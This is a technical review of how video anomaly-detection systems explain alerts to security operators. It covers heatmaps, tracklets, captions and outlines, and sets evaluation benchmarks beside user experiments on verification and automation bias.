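DAART also calculates "strangeness", a measure of how unusual new sensor readings are. The operator first chooses which sensors and conditions to monitor, for example the north fence at night. The system builds a statistical model of normal readings under those conditions and compares each new reading with it. It does this separately for each type of sensor, such as cameras and microphones, and then merges the results.

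The alert contains a video clip, the time of the event and a chart that compares the event's strangeness score with earlier scores. An operator could use the chart to tell an isolated peak from one of many on a windy night. But if the chart plots only the combined score, the operator can't tell from it whether a peak at two in the morning came from the electrician's torch or the bottle breaking in the street. The operator can also change the score that triggers an alert.

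DAART updates its model of normal activity with every new reading, so it should gradually treat repeated events as less unusual. This would reduce false alarms if the electrician came every night, but it could also cause DAART to miss an intruder who returned every night to study the fence.

### A normal scene for comparison

Smith-Renner and colleagues also propose explaining an alarm with a box around the unusual part of the image and a normal example for comparison. To place the box, the software would trace activity in the networks' hidden layers back to the areas of the image that contributed most to the result.

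One way to get the normal example is for the system to search its records for the normal frame most similar to the unusual one, which it could then display side by side. The operator would be comparing two real pictures, but some of the differences between them would be irrelevant. If a van were parked by the fence in only one of them, the operator might mistake it for the cause of the alarm.

Alternatively, the system could remove the unusual features from the encoding of the current frame and generate a new picture from what remains. In principle, the two pictures would differ only in what made the scene unusual. If the new picture still contained the electrician but not his torch, the operator would learn that the torch had caused the alert. However, this picture would have the same weakness as a replay, because it would look like a recording of something that never happened. If the software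 accidentally changed the fence as well, that change would also look like part of the reason for the alert.

A mock-up of the full display shows a cloud that the system has labelled a "smoke bomb", with fire and fog as alternatives. It gives a confidence of 99.71%, but this refers to whether the scene is unusual, not whether the cloud is a smoke bomb, so an unusual bank of fog could score just as highly. An operator in a hurry might easily take the number to mean that an attack was almost certain.

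Smith-Renner and colleagues also cite earlier research that supports showing confidence only when it is high, because low confidence figures reduce trust. This might improve trust ratings, but operators would lose a warning about the alerts that most need checking. If operators' trust is meant to match the system's reliability, they should trust a doubtful alert less.

The proposed user study would have recruited people online to spot suspicious behaviour in street video or attacks in a computer game. Only the explanations would have differed between groups. The researchers would have measured how well people and software performed together, as well as trust, frustration and perceived complexity. No results seem to have been published. Smith-Renner and colleagues wanted a task that people without security expertise could do, so even a clear result would have needed a further test with operators.

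### Boxes and tracks around objects

A box is easier to produce if the system analyses separate objects instead of whole frames. *Tracklet-based Explainable Video Anomaly Localization* (Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller, 2024) describes such a system, which also provides a normal example. The system represents each object by a "tracklet", which combines the object's appearance, size and location with its path over a few frames, usually ten.

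The system finds objects in two ways. An object detector draws boxes around 80 familiar types of thing, such as people and cars. A second method detects movement by estimating how far each pixel has shifted since the last frame. It groups neighbouring pixels that have moved together and draws a box around each group of at least 120 pixels, so the system can also mark moving objects that the detector does not recognise. If both methods find the same object, the system keeps the detector's box, which Singh and colleagues found to be more accurate in crowds and less affected by shadows.

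To make a track, the software picks nine moving pixels inside the box and follows them to the next frame. It shifts the box by the median of their movements, so a few bad estimates have little effect. It repeats this until it has ten positions.

Like the system of Mumcu and colleagues, which compares sentences, this one stores a varied sample of normal examples from the same scene and scores each new object by its difference from the closest one. On one set of videos, it kept 673 of 7,050 tracklets. It calculates the difference between two objects as follows:

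difference = max(L, P, A, S)

Here L, P, A and S are the differences in location, path, appearance and size. The system measures each in standard deviations above the average difference between normal objects, so all four are on a common scale.

Suppose the closest example to the electrician is a guard walking along the same stretch of fence, and the differences are 0.2 for location, 2.5 for path, 0.6 for appearance and 0.1 for size (the numbers are invented). The electrician's score is the largest difference, 2.5, because he stopped and the guard kept walking. If he had moved as the guard did, his score would have been at most 0.6. "Unusual path" is therefore a faithful reason for the alarm, and the operator can check it by comparing the two tracks.

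The display puts the unusual object beside the closest normal one, with their pictures, sizes, locations and paths. It adds the four differences between them and an automatic sentence such as "This is anomalous because it is an unusual object class with an unusual trajectory." Singh and colleagues give the example of a cyclist riding outside the bike lane. The closest normal object is a car, because only cars normally use that part of the road, so the explanation refers to an unusual type of object and an unusual path. A person would say that the cyclist was in the wrong place, but the operator has to work that out from the explanation.

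The path drawing can also mislead. The software enlarges short paths to fill the available space, so a slow shuffle and a sprint may look equally long. An operator who overlooked the average speed shown underneath could miss that a person was running, even when that was the only unusual thing about them.

At 25 frames a second, ten frames last 0.4 seconds. The tracklet could show that the electrician was standing still, but not that he stood there for 40 seconds. To report loitering, a system would have to track him for longer. Singh and colleagues found that 15 frames gave slightly worse results than ten, probably because tracking errors build up.

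They measured how well the system finds unusual activity but did not test the display on operators. On Street Scene, a collection of videos of a two-lane street, their method scored 30.9% for finding abnormal areas within frames and 72.9% for finding abnormal tracks, compared with 24.3% and 64.5% for the best earlier method. These scores average the results over settings that produce between zero and one false detection per frame. One per frame would mean 25 false detections a second on an ordinary camera, so the scores are weak evidence of how the method would perform at the much lower rates that a control room could tolerate.

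### Comparisons in a commercial product

Some commercial software also compares events with normal activity. icetana AI (2026), which sells video analysis to security teams, announced a feature called Event Explainability in February 2026. According to the company's product page, the operator clicks a question mark beside an event to read a short reason, and a green box marks the relevant area of the video. One example reads, "3 people were in the scene, 50% more than this time last week."

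An operator can understand this sentence in a few seconds and check the count by looking at the video. But "50% more" means only that there were two people last week and three this week. If two people were present at that hour on average, and they came and went independently, three or more would be present about a third of the time. A chart of the last ten weeks would help the operator much more than a single comparison, especially if the previous week included a public holiday.

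The announcement does not explain how the detector works, so the sentence could report the calculation that raised the alert or a comparison the software made afterwards. icetana AI claims that the feature leads to faster responses, better decisions and greater trust, but provides no supporting test results.

### Heatmaps and the choice of display

Systems that process the whole frame can use a heatmap instead. The software estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output and colours it accordingly. The heatmap can cover irregular areas such as smoke, but a bright patch over the electrician's hands could be due to the torch, the hands or the junction box behind them.

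In video, the colours may cover both moving objects and the background. *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the US and British defence research programme DAIS, describes Selective Relevance, a method that highlights what changes between frames. It is fast enough to run on live video using a small processor near the sensor. *VADR* (Taylor, Hiley and colleagues, 2020) uses a method for video and sound that separates changing information from the rest, so that users can focus on it.

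Such a filter would help an operator notice the moving torch beam at the depot, but it could also hide the real cause of an alarm. If the detector had reacted mainly to the darkness of the scene, a heatmap that showed only changes would still direct the operator to the torch. Researchers can check for this by altering the highlighted area and measuring whether the detector's score changes.

Braines, Preece and Harborne (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations for AI-based Multisensor Fusion*, give three reasons why even an accurate heatmap may be the wrong choice. The recipient may have a device that cannot display it. The image might reveal a camera position that has to stay secret. And some users need to know the cause, which a heatmap does not show. All three problems could arise at the depot if the operator had to explain the alarm by radio to a guard walking towards the fence.

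Their solution is to convert the picture into text. They separate generating an explanation from communicating it, so that a system can combine the two in different ways for different users. For example, the operator could receive a heatmap, while the guard could receive the message "The system reacted to a bright light at the north fence."

*Achieving Useful AI Explanations in a High-Tempo Complex Environment* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2019) extends this to a conversation in which the user can ask for more detail. The guard might ask whether the light was moving, or whether another sensor had also reacted.

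However, the software has to choose a word for the coloured area, and it could again mislabel the torch as a cutting tool. The operator can check the word against the coloured area in the footage, but the guard has only the word. Some systems reduce this problem by outlining each object that the text mentions, but seeing the outlines also requires a screen.

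## When an explanation should help and when it should mislead

An explanation can direct an operator to the right part of a clip or add a fact that the clip does not contain, and either might make the check quicker. It can also mislead the operator into accepting a false alert or distract them from the rest of the scene, and it takes time to read. Most theories about which of these will happen come from research on people who receive AI advice, and little of that research has involved alarms.

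Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed only from a model's input and output tells a perfectly rational person nothing new if they already have both. The box around the electrician at the depot, for example, adds no information to the clip and the alert, so it can help only because real operators overlook things. The result does not apply to explanations that draw on something the operator cannot see, such as another sensor or a record of normal activity. Even a perfect observer could therefore learn something from a comparison with last week's headcount, whereas a description of the clip could only save them effort.

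### Explanations that an operator can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the system's answer. If software reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the path, they must solve the maze themselves or trust the answer. But if software labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced that label, the person still has to read the whole review, because those phrases may be praise even though the review ends by condemning the film.

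By this standard, "A person is standing at the north fence" is a useful explanation, because the operator can check it by looking at the fence. "His behaviour suggests an attempted break-in" is a poor one, because no frame shows what the man intends.

Some explanations can be proved wrong without showing whether the alert itself is false. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. An operator who finds only a fence post inside the detector's box knows that the box is wrong, but not whether the fence is clear. If the detector had reacted to a real intruder but drawn the box around the post beside him, an operator who looked only inside the box would dismiss a real alert.

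Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. One of the 24 tasks involved kitchen videos, where the footage could in principle have settled the question, so another reader might have classified it differently.

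Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. The home-care tool from Murcia fits this view, because a different program from the one that raised the alarm wrote the text report, yet a carer could still check the report against the sensor readings. But an operator sees many alerts from the same detector, and faithful explanations could teach them what kinds of mistakes it makes. Fok and Weld accept that faithfulness may help in this way over time.

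Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. A notice that a camera has raised 30 false alarms since it started raining would not show whether the next alarm is real, but it could make an operator look more carefully. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by about 7. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. A test of boxes in surveillance video should include a group that sees boxes in random places.

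Written reasons did not help people check an AI's answers in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether the AI's answers to maths problems were correct, each seeing eight answers with the AI's written reasoning and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. That difference is too small to show that the reasoning did harm.

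Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to test ways of improving the reasoning. Changing its style or how confident it sounded did not make errors easier to detect. Adding outside information did, for example by comparing the answer with the AI's other attempts at the same problem. If this also applies to alarms, rewriting an alert more clearly will help less than adding a reading from a second sensor.

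### Whether a check is worth the effort

An operator who can check an explanation may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. In a simplified form, a person checks when

chance that checking changes the decision × value of the better decision > effort of checking

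An explanation can reduce the effort, but only if using it is easier than doing the task without it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions beside it ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

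On the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the highlighted line accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. On smaller mazes the line made no clear difference, probably because people could solve them without much help. The written directions described the same route, but people given them accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. They had to match every word to a square, which may have been as much work as solving the maze.

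People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people tried this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions.

Every wrong explanation in these studies contained an obvious fault, such as a line through a wall. If a vision-language model mistakes a torch for a cutting tool, its sentence contains no such obvious fault, and the operator has to find the mistake in the footage.

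The easy option is also different for alarms. The AI in the maze studies was usually right, so people could save effort by agreeing with it. If nine out of ten alerts are false, an operator can save effort by dismissing them. The same theory then implies that hard-to-use explanations will lead to missed intruders more than to overreliance.

### Automation bias and repeated false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for other evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) warns that people may miss a system's errors because they rely on it too much, and reports that remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Explanations could make the problem worse. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which merely adding an explanation made people trust AI more, in one case regardless of the explanation's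 quality.

An explanation shown before the operator watches the clip also suggests what to look for. An operator who has just read "man with a cutting tool" will probably look at the man's hands and may not notice a second man by the gate.

Some readiness to believe an alert is reasonable. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best strategy is to require less evidence of a threat when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. Operators are biased only if they reduce the evidence they require by more than the system's record justifies.

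Wiczorek and Meyer cite studies in which operators responded more slowly and less often after many false alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. If 10% of alerts are real and alerts are independent of one another, there is about a 12% chance that the next 20 are all false. Operators will therefore regularly face long runs of false alarms.

The same operator could trust a system too much at first and too little later. As Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) explain in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people often assume that an unfamiliar machine is perfect and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. Better performance can restore some of this trust, but not the original blind faith. A persuasive explanation might therefore harm a new operator's decisions but help someone who has spent a year dismissing false alarms, and a short experiment with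 newcomers would miss that benefit.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An operator receives 200 alerts, of which 20 are real, and checks them under three conditions.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts confirmed (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| False alerts confirmed (of 180) | 36 (20%) | 63 (35%) | 18 (10%) |
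| Accuracy | 80% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Precision | 31% | 22% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

For the persuasive explanation, the calculation is

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.35) = 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67

c = −0.5 × [z(0.90) + z(0.35)] = −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.39) = −0.45

With either explanation, the operator confirms two more real alerts than without one, but only the informative explanation raises d′. The persuasive explanation only moves the criterion, and the operator could have achieved almost the same result without any explanation by confirming alerts more readily. At a d′ of 1.68, confirming 90% of real alerts means also confirming about 34% of false ones.

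Shifting operators' criterion towards confirming alerts can still be worthwhile. Compared with no explanation, the persuasive explanation produces 27 more false confirmations and two fewer misses, so it is better if missing an intruder is more than 13.5 times as bad as sending guards out for nothing. However, a manager might get the same result by telling operators to confirm alerts when in doubt.

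The effect also depends on the operator's starting criterion. If repeated false alarms have raised it to 0.5 and d′ is still 1.68, the operator confirms about 13 real alerts and 16 false ones. Accuracy rises to about 88%, but the operator misses seven intruders instead of four. A persuasive explanation that lowered the criterion by 0.45 would bring the results almost back to those in the first column of the table.

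Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in a real experiment. They asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, while others received a yes/no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation. Compared with no help, the recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 on its own and by 0.34 with an explanation. Neither significantly changed d′ or accuracy.

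The explanation came with information about uncertainty, so the text may not have caused all of the larger shift. Benk and Miller also do not report directly testing the difference between 0.19 and 0.34. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion shifted no less. This is a reason to doubt that experience alone protects security operators, although nobody in the study was doing security work.

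A fourth group explored the evidence without receiving a recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of people with no help. But it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. The design would also be hard to copy in a control room, because an alert is already a recommendation.

More explanation can also make a checker more sceptical. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an AI's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught nearly every wrong recommendation, with or without an explanation of how the AI had reached it. But some models rejected more correct recommendations when the explanations were more detailed. In the most affected model, the rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%.

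Chen and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by labelling each review with the restaurant it described. Without the labels, the models often could not connect the evidence to the recommendation. Human operators may behave differently, but a long alert gives them more claims to doubt, and they might dismiss a real intruder because they cannot find one minor detail in the clip.

### Predictions for text, replays and annotated video

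These theories lead to predictions that researchers can test by measuring d′ and c separately for each form of explanation.

Text should raise d′ when it adds something that the clip lacks or specifies exactly where and when to look. "Bright light beside the junction box at 02:00:10" should work better than "suspicious activity at the fence". Text that only interprets the clip should mainly shift the criterion. The direction of the shift is harder to predict, because a new operator may believe a fluent account while a sceptical one may find more in it to doubt. Text should also be less useful when the operator has to match many words to a crowded picture, as with the written directions in the maze studies.

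A replay should help most when an event lasts for hours or spans several cameras. It should do the most harm when the system has misidentified something, because an operator who watches only the replay cannot discover the error. Showing the raw sensor readings in the replay, as the Murcia tool does, or placing the video clip beside it should reduce this risk.

Annotated video should make checking easiest, because the marking and the evidence are in the same place. Its advantage should be largest when the target is small or hard to find, and close to zero when a single figure fills the screen, just as the highlighted line made little difference on small mazes. A misplaced box should be worse than no box if it draws attention away from a real intruder. Adding the label "intruder" to a correctly placed box should lower the criterion more than it raises d′.

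Annotated video should also be the most likely to lead operators back to the footage, since they cannot look at the markings without seeing some of the recording. Text should lead them back if it names a place and time, or if they can click on it to open the right moment of the clip. A replay should be the least likely to lead them back, because they may think it makes the recording unnecessary. Researchers can test this by recording whether operators open the clip, or by tracking their eyes, as in a study of verifiable explanations described later.

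If a notice about a camera's recent false alarms raised d′, even though operators could not use it to verify any single alert, that would support Guo and colleagues against Fok and Weld. If only explanations that operators could check against the footage raised d′, that would favour Fok and Weld's account. Where operators look could also help decide between the theories.

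## Tests of explanations without operators

Computer-vision researchers usually test an explanation by comparing it with a reference that describes or outlines what really happened. Nobody has to verify an alert, so researchers can run these tests on thousands of videos. The tests can show that a caption is wrong, or that a heatmap has little to do with the detector's output, but the result depends heavily on how researchers make the comparison.

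### Comparing a caption with a reference text

The simplest methods compare wording. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its basic form,

score = 2 × words in the shared series ÷ total words in both texts

Suppose an intruder cuts the depot's fence one night, and the reference reads "A guard stops a man who is cutting the north fence."

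| Caption | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A man stops a guard who is cutting the north fence | Wrong person | 0.82 |
| A guard stops a man who is painting the north fence | Wrong action | 0.91 |
| Security staff catch someone damaging the perimeter | None | 0.11 |

The first caption accuses the guard and the second turns a break-in into maintenance, but both score far higher than the correct caption.

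*TAU-Bench* measured how well such scores match human opinion. People watched videos and rated whether each part of a model's caption was consistent with the video. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, had a correlation of 0.56.

### Language models as judges

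Many researchers now have a language model score the caption against the reference. In *VAGU & GtS* (2025), the score is based on the subject, the scene, the course of events and their impact. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026) used the same four criteria on a 1-to-10 scale and found that the scores varied less between groups of videos than word-overlap scores did. This is weak evidence that the scores are right, because a model that gave every caption the same score would show no variation.

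*FineVAU* (Pereira, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures for scoring written reports on surveillance videos with rankings by eight experts, whose experience was mostly in computer vision or similar research. For each of 60 videos, three of the experts ranked three reports. ROUGE-L, which compares words, had a correlation of 0.47 with their rankings. Two existing language-model judges reached 0.42 and 0.53, so using a language model was not clearly better than using ROUGE-L.

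FineVAU's own judge reached a correlation of 0.61. It checks whether the report correctly mentions each item on a list of the video's events, participants and locations. However, Pereira and colleagues used the same rankings to set the weight of each category. With equal weights, the correlation was only 0.51.

The rankings also tested mainly whether a judge noticed omissions. The best report covered everything important, the middle one left out some details, and the worst failed to describe the abnormal event. A judge could therefore do well without noticing invented details, such as a torch described as a cutting tool.

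TAU-Bench's judge includes a check for contradictions:

score = C × s × (1 − 0.38 × p)

Here s is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how similar the caption and the reference are in meaning. C is 0 if the caption contradicts the reference or the video, and 1 otherwise. The penalty p is the amount by which s exceeds a word-overlap score. The caption that accuses the guard should get a C of 0 and therefore a score of 0. But the formula also penalises correct captions that use unusual words. If "Security staff catch someone damaging the perimeter" had an s of 0.9 and a word overlap of 0.1, its score would fall to 0.63.

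This measure had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, or 0.71 without the contradiction check. The result is more convincing than FineVAU's because the researchers set the penalty on one group of videos and tested it on another.

Pereira and colleagues also used their judge to score five small open models. The models averaged 61% for locations but only 12% for events. They often described abnormal events as normal, for example by calling a fight a conversation. An operator who believed such a caption might dismiss a real alert. Both omissions and mistakes lower the event score, and the videos average more than 11 events each, so even an accurate report would score badly if it were short. Larger models may do better.

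### X-MAN and fixed labels

Researchers can avoid judging free text by having the system choose its explanation from a fixed list. Szymanowicz, Charles and Cipolla took this approach in *X-MAN* (2021), which presents what they describe as the first dataset for evaluating explanations of anomalies. People labelled 22,722 abnormal frames from three existing video collections with the reasons each was abnormal. Of the 40,618 labels, 22,640 name an action, such as "ride, bicycle", and 14,828 name an object. The rest concern something in an unusual place.

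The system tested on this dataset describes each person-object pair with 112 numbers, which cover how the two interact, what the object is and how large the person appears. It compares these numbers with those of normal events and reports which ones contributed most to the difference. The explanation therefore comes from the same calculation that raised the alarm.

Szymanowicz and colleagues scored the system by mean average precision, which is high if the system gives each label its highest scores in the frames where that label is correct. The measure averages over labels, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The system scored 42.1% on the easiest collection and 11.7% on the hardest, even though the researchers left out interactions that it had not learned to recognise. Without information about interactions, the scores fell to 21.2% and 7.6%.

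Some wrong labels could still be useful to an operator. The published false alarms include one labelled "fire hydrant" and one labelled "tie", and Szymanowicz and colleagues point out that such labels help reveal when the object detector has made a mistake. They did not test this with operators.

X-MAN does not seem to have become a common standard. The survey *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists two methods tested on it, both by Szymanowicz and co-workers.

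### Captions tied to an outlined person

A system can caption an event correctly but identify the wrong participant. In one TAU-Bench example, a black car hits a fuel pump at a gas station. A model described the accident plausibly but tracked a different vehicle when asked to outline the car responsible.

Researchers score outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the system's outline and the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. IoU is the Jaccard index applied to areas. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half have an IoU of only 0.33.

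Song, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection*, score the text and the outline together. They added 3,445 captions, each describing one person or object involved in an abnormal event, to eight video collections. More than half (1,766) describe traffic incidents in driving videos. Only 295 are for videos in UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of surveillance footage of real crimes and accidents.

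They produced the captions in four stages.

1. A vision-language model describes the whole video.
2. People draw boxes around the perpetrators and the victims or targets, and mark which is which.
3. A program called SAM2 turns each box into an outline and follows it from frame to frame.
4. A vision-language model receives cropped images of each outlined person or object, together with the first description, and describes its appearance and movement.

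People chose the participants, but a model wrote the reference captions. One reference caption, for a burglary, describes a man in a light-coloured shirt who is also shirtless in some frames. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compares each tested caption with the reference, so a correct caption could lose marks because the reference is wrong.

Three systems that produce both text and outlines had the following results on UCF-Crime. Caption quality, IoU and the combined score are out of 100.

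| System | Caption quality | IoU | Combined score | Extra participants per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGLaMM | 3.7 | 22.0 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| InternVL3 + SAM2 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 12.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL + SAM2 | 19.1 | 27.8 | 17.2 | 0.37 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of caption quality and IoU, so it is low if either is low. For Qwen3-VL, the harmonic mean of the two averages would be 22.6, but the published score is 17.2, presumably because Song and colleagues calculated the score separately for each video or participant and good captions often came with poor outlines.

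The systems were much worse at describing victims and targets than perpetrators. Qwen3-VL's captions scored 25.9 for perpetrators but 4.7 for victims and targets, and its IoU fell from 37.1 to 8.0. Song and colleagues suggest that victims' reactions are less visible and that other people or objects often hide them. This weakness matters when an operator has to work out who attacked whom.

An accurate outline makes a caption easier to verify because it shows the operator which man is supposed to be reaching into the bag. The caption may still not reflect what caused a detector to raise an alarm. Song and colleagues do not test this, since they compare the text and outline only with the event.

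### Counting invented details

Judges' scores mix invented details with omissions and differences in wording. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), which concerns driving scenes, counts the inventions separately. For each caption,

hallucination rate = objects mentioned but not present ÷ all objects mentioned

The alert that described the electrician's torch as a cutting tool could be counted as naming four objects: the man, his clothing, the tool and the fence. Only the tool is wrong, so the rate would be 25%. The suggestion of an attempted break-in is probably the claim most likely to mislead the operator, but it does not affect the rate because it names no object.

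A caption that mentions very little can also have a low rate, so the same research measures how often captions leave out safety-critical objects. If a man with a gun is standing at the fence, the caption "A man is standing at the fence" would have a rate of 0%, but leaving out the gun would be a serious omission.

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) covers more kinds of error, including wrong counts, positions, actions and order of events. It uses 2,000 examples to test programs that look for errors in text about general videos, so it does not measure how often captions of security footage are wrong.

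Cavasin and colleagues asked four models yes/no questions about single frames of UCF-Crime videos, such as whether a frame showed fighting. Their "hallucination" score penalises a model that keeps answering yes. This is a reasonable way to look for excessive alerts, and the overall score that includes it ranked the models in the same order as their false-positive rates on 5,909 manually checked frames. But it doesn't measure hallucination in the sense of invented details, such as describing a torch as a cutting tool, because the models only answered yes or no.

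Song and colleagues' count of extra participants comes closer to measuring how often surveillance captions contain invented content. The count includes every supposed perpetrator, victim or target whose outline does not match a correct one. Qwen3-VL produced about one extra participant for every three UCF-Crime videos, but 9.5 per video on Ped2, a collection of pedestrian scenes, where it often treated nearly everyone and everything visible as part of the anomaly.

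Most of those extra participants were therefore probably real people whom the system had wrongly identified as involved. The count can also include the right person with a badly drawn outline. A count of zero may not mean that the explanations are good. InternVL3 with SAM2 named no extra participants on Ped2, but its caption quality there was only 0.5 out of 100.

### Whether heatmaps reflect the detector

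Researchers have no agreed way to test whether a heatmap is faithful. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) note in *ODExAI* that there are no established standards for evaluating explanations of object detectors.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Video Explainability Methods via Anomaly Localization* (Zhang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, EUSIPCO 2023) tested eight kinds of heatmap on a neural network that classifies 20-frame video clips. The network, trained on footage of pedestrians in which cars, bicycles and skateboards count as abnormal, classified 89% of the test clips correctly.

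The researchers measured faithfulness by gradually blurring the hottest areas of a clip and recording how much the predicted probability of an anomaly changed. A large change suggests that the network had relied on those areas. They also did the reverse, starting with a blurred clip and restoring the hottest areas first.

They measured stability by comparing how accurately the heatmap located the anomaly across frames. The variation is the standard deviation of this accuracy divided by its mean, so a lower figure means greater stability. The table shows four of the eight methods, with results averaged over 40 clips.

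| Method | Change after blurring | IoU with the anomaly | Variation between frames | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, large patches | 0.299 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 7.9 seconds |
| Occlusion, small patches | 0.201 | 0.099 | 0.241 | 10 minutes 23 seconds |
| LIME | 0.282 | 0.152 | 0.134 | 3.2 seconds |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.5 seconds |

Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures the effect on the output. LIME hides several patches at once and uses a simple model to estimate the effect of each. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

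Guided backpropagation was the fastest and most stable of the eight methods and had the second-highest IoU. But blurring the areas it highlighted hardly changed the model's output, a weakness that testing location alone would not have revealed.

The test may exaggerate the differences in faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues chose which pixels to blur by their heat, rather than blurring the same number for every method. Guided backpropagation highlights scattered pixels, while occlusion highlights whole patches, so the test may have left more of the anomaly visible with guided backpropagation. Blurring also creates unnatural images, and the network may react to them unpredictably.

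*Quantitative Evaluation* calls KernelSHAP the least stable method, but its own results show that occlusion with small patches varied more. That method is also far too slow for an operator who has less than a minute to check an alarm.

In *A systematic benchmarking of XAI methods for weapon recognition for video surveillance*, AlSuwaidi, Kurugollu and colleagues (2026) compared three heatmap methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM) on a network that classifies whole videos. They report that Grad-CAM++ was best for "computability and interpretability", but neither quality is the same as faithfulness.

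### Good explanations and good decisions

These tests can show whether a caption matches its reference, whether an outline surrounds the right person, and whether a heatmap highlights something the detector used. They can therefore rule out some explanations before an operator sees them, such as a caption that wrongly identifies the guard as the offender.

Tests without operators cannot establish whether an explanation improves verification. The explanation "A man in dark clothes is standing by the north fence" could get a perfect score but add nothing to what an operator sees in the clip. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people became more accurate even when the highlighted words were random, although those highlights would have failed a faithfulness test.

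The benchmarks also focus on real anomalies, although most of an operator's alerts may be false. X-MAN labels only abnormal frames, and Song and colleagues caption only participants in abnormal events. TAU-Bench reports that six models recognised between 89% and 98% of its abnormal videos, but a model that called every video abnormal would score 100% on this measure. A system could therefore do well on all three benchmarks and still describe a harmless person, such as an electrician, as a burglar.

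Researchers could add false alarms to these benchmarks and check whether the explanation reveals the mistake. Finding out whether operators would notice the mistake, and whether they would still confirm the real alerts, requires experiments in which people make the decisions.

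## Experiments in which people check alerts against video

Researchers have compared how people judge the same kind of footage with and without an explanation. Participants saw pictures of kitchens, cattle and open countryside, and judged whether software was right about what a camera had recorded. Operators make the same kind of decision when they verify an alarm, although nobody in the pictures was trying to avoid detection.

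Other researchers have compared ways of arranging alerts on a crowded screen when people can view the footage but have little time to do so. None of the experiments in this section included working security operators.

### Accurate, inaccurate and absent explanations

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested the kitchen version of the two-layer system described earlier, in which a probabilistic model corrects a neural network's labels. They recruited 160 people online and split them into four groups of 40.

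| Group | AI's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | Not shown | None |
| Answer only | Shown | None |
| Accurate explanation | Shown | The system's own |
| Inaccurate explanation | Shown | Taken from a different question |

Each participant answered 20 yes/no questions about what happened in four cooking videos. Everyone could play the videos from any point, with no time limit. The explanation marked the relevant parts of the video with bars under the picture, and clicking a bar started the video there. It also included the AI's scores and its three most likely combinations. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 questions, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

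People with accurate explanations made fewer mistakes than any other group and were faster than the two groups without explanations. The AI's answer alone made no significant difference to mistakes or speed compared with the video alone. People with inaccurate explanations made more mistakes than both groups without explanations, although they worked faster than the answer-only group. Nourani and colleagues plot the averages without listing them, so the size of the differences is less clear than their direction.

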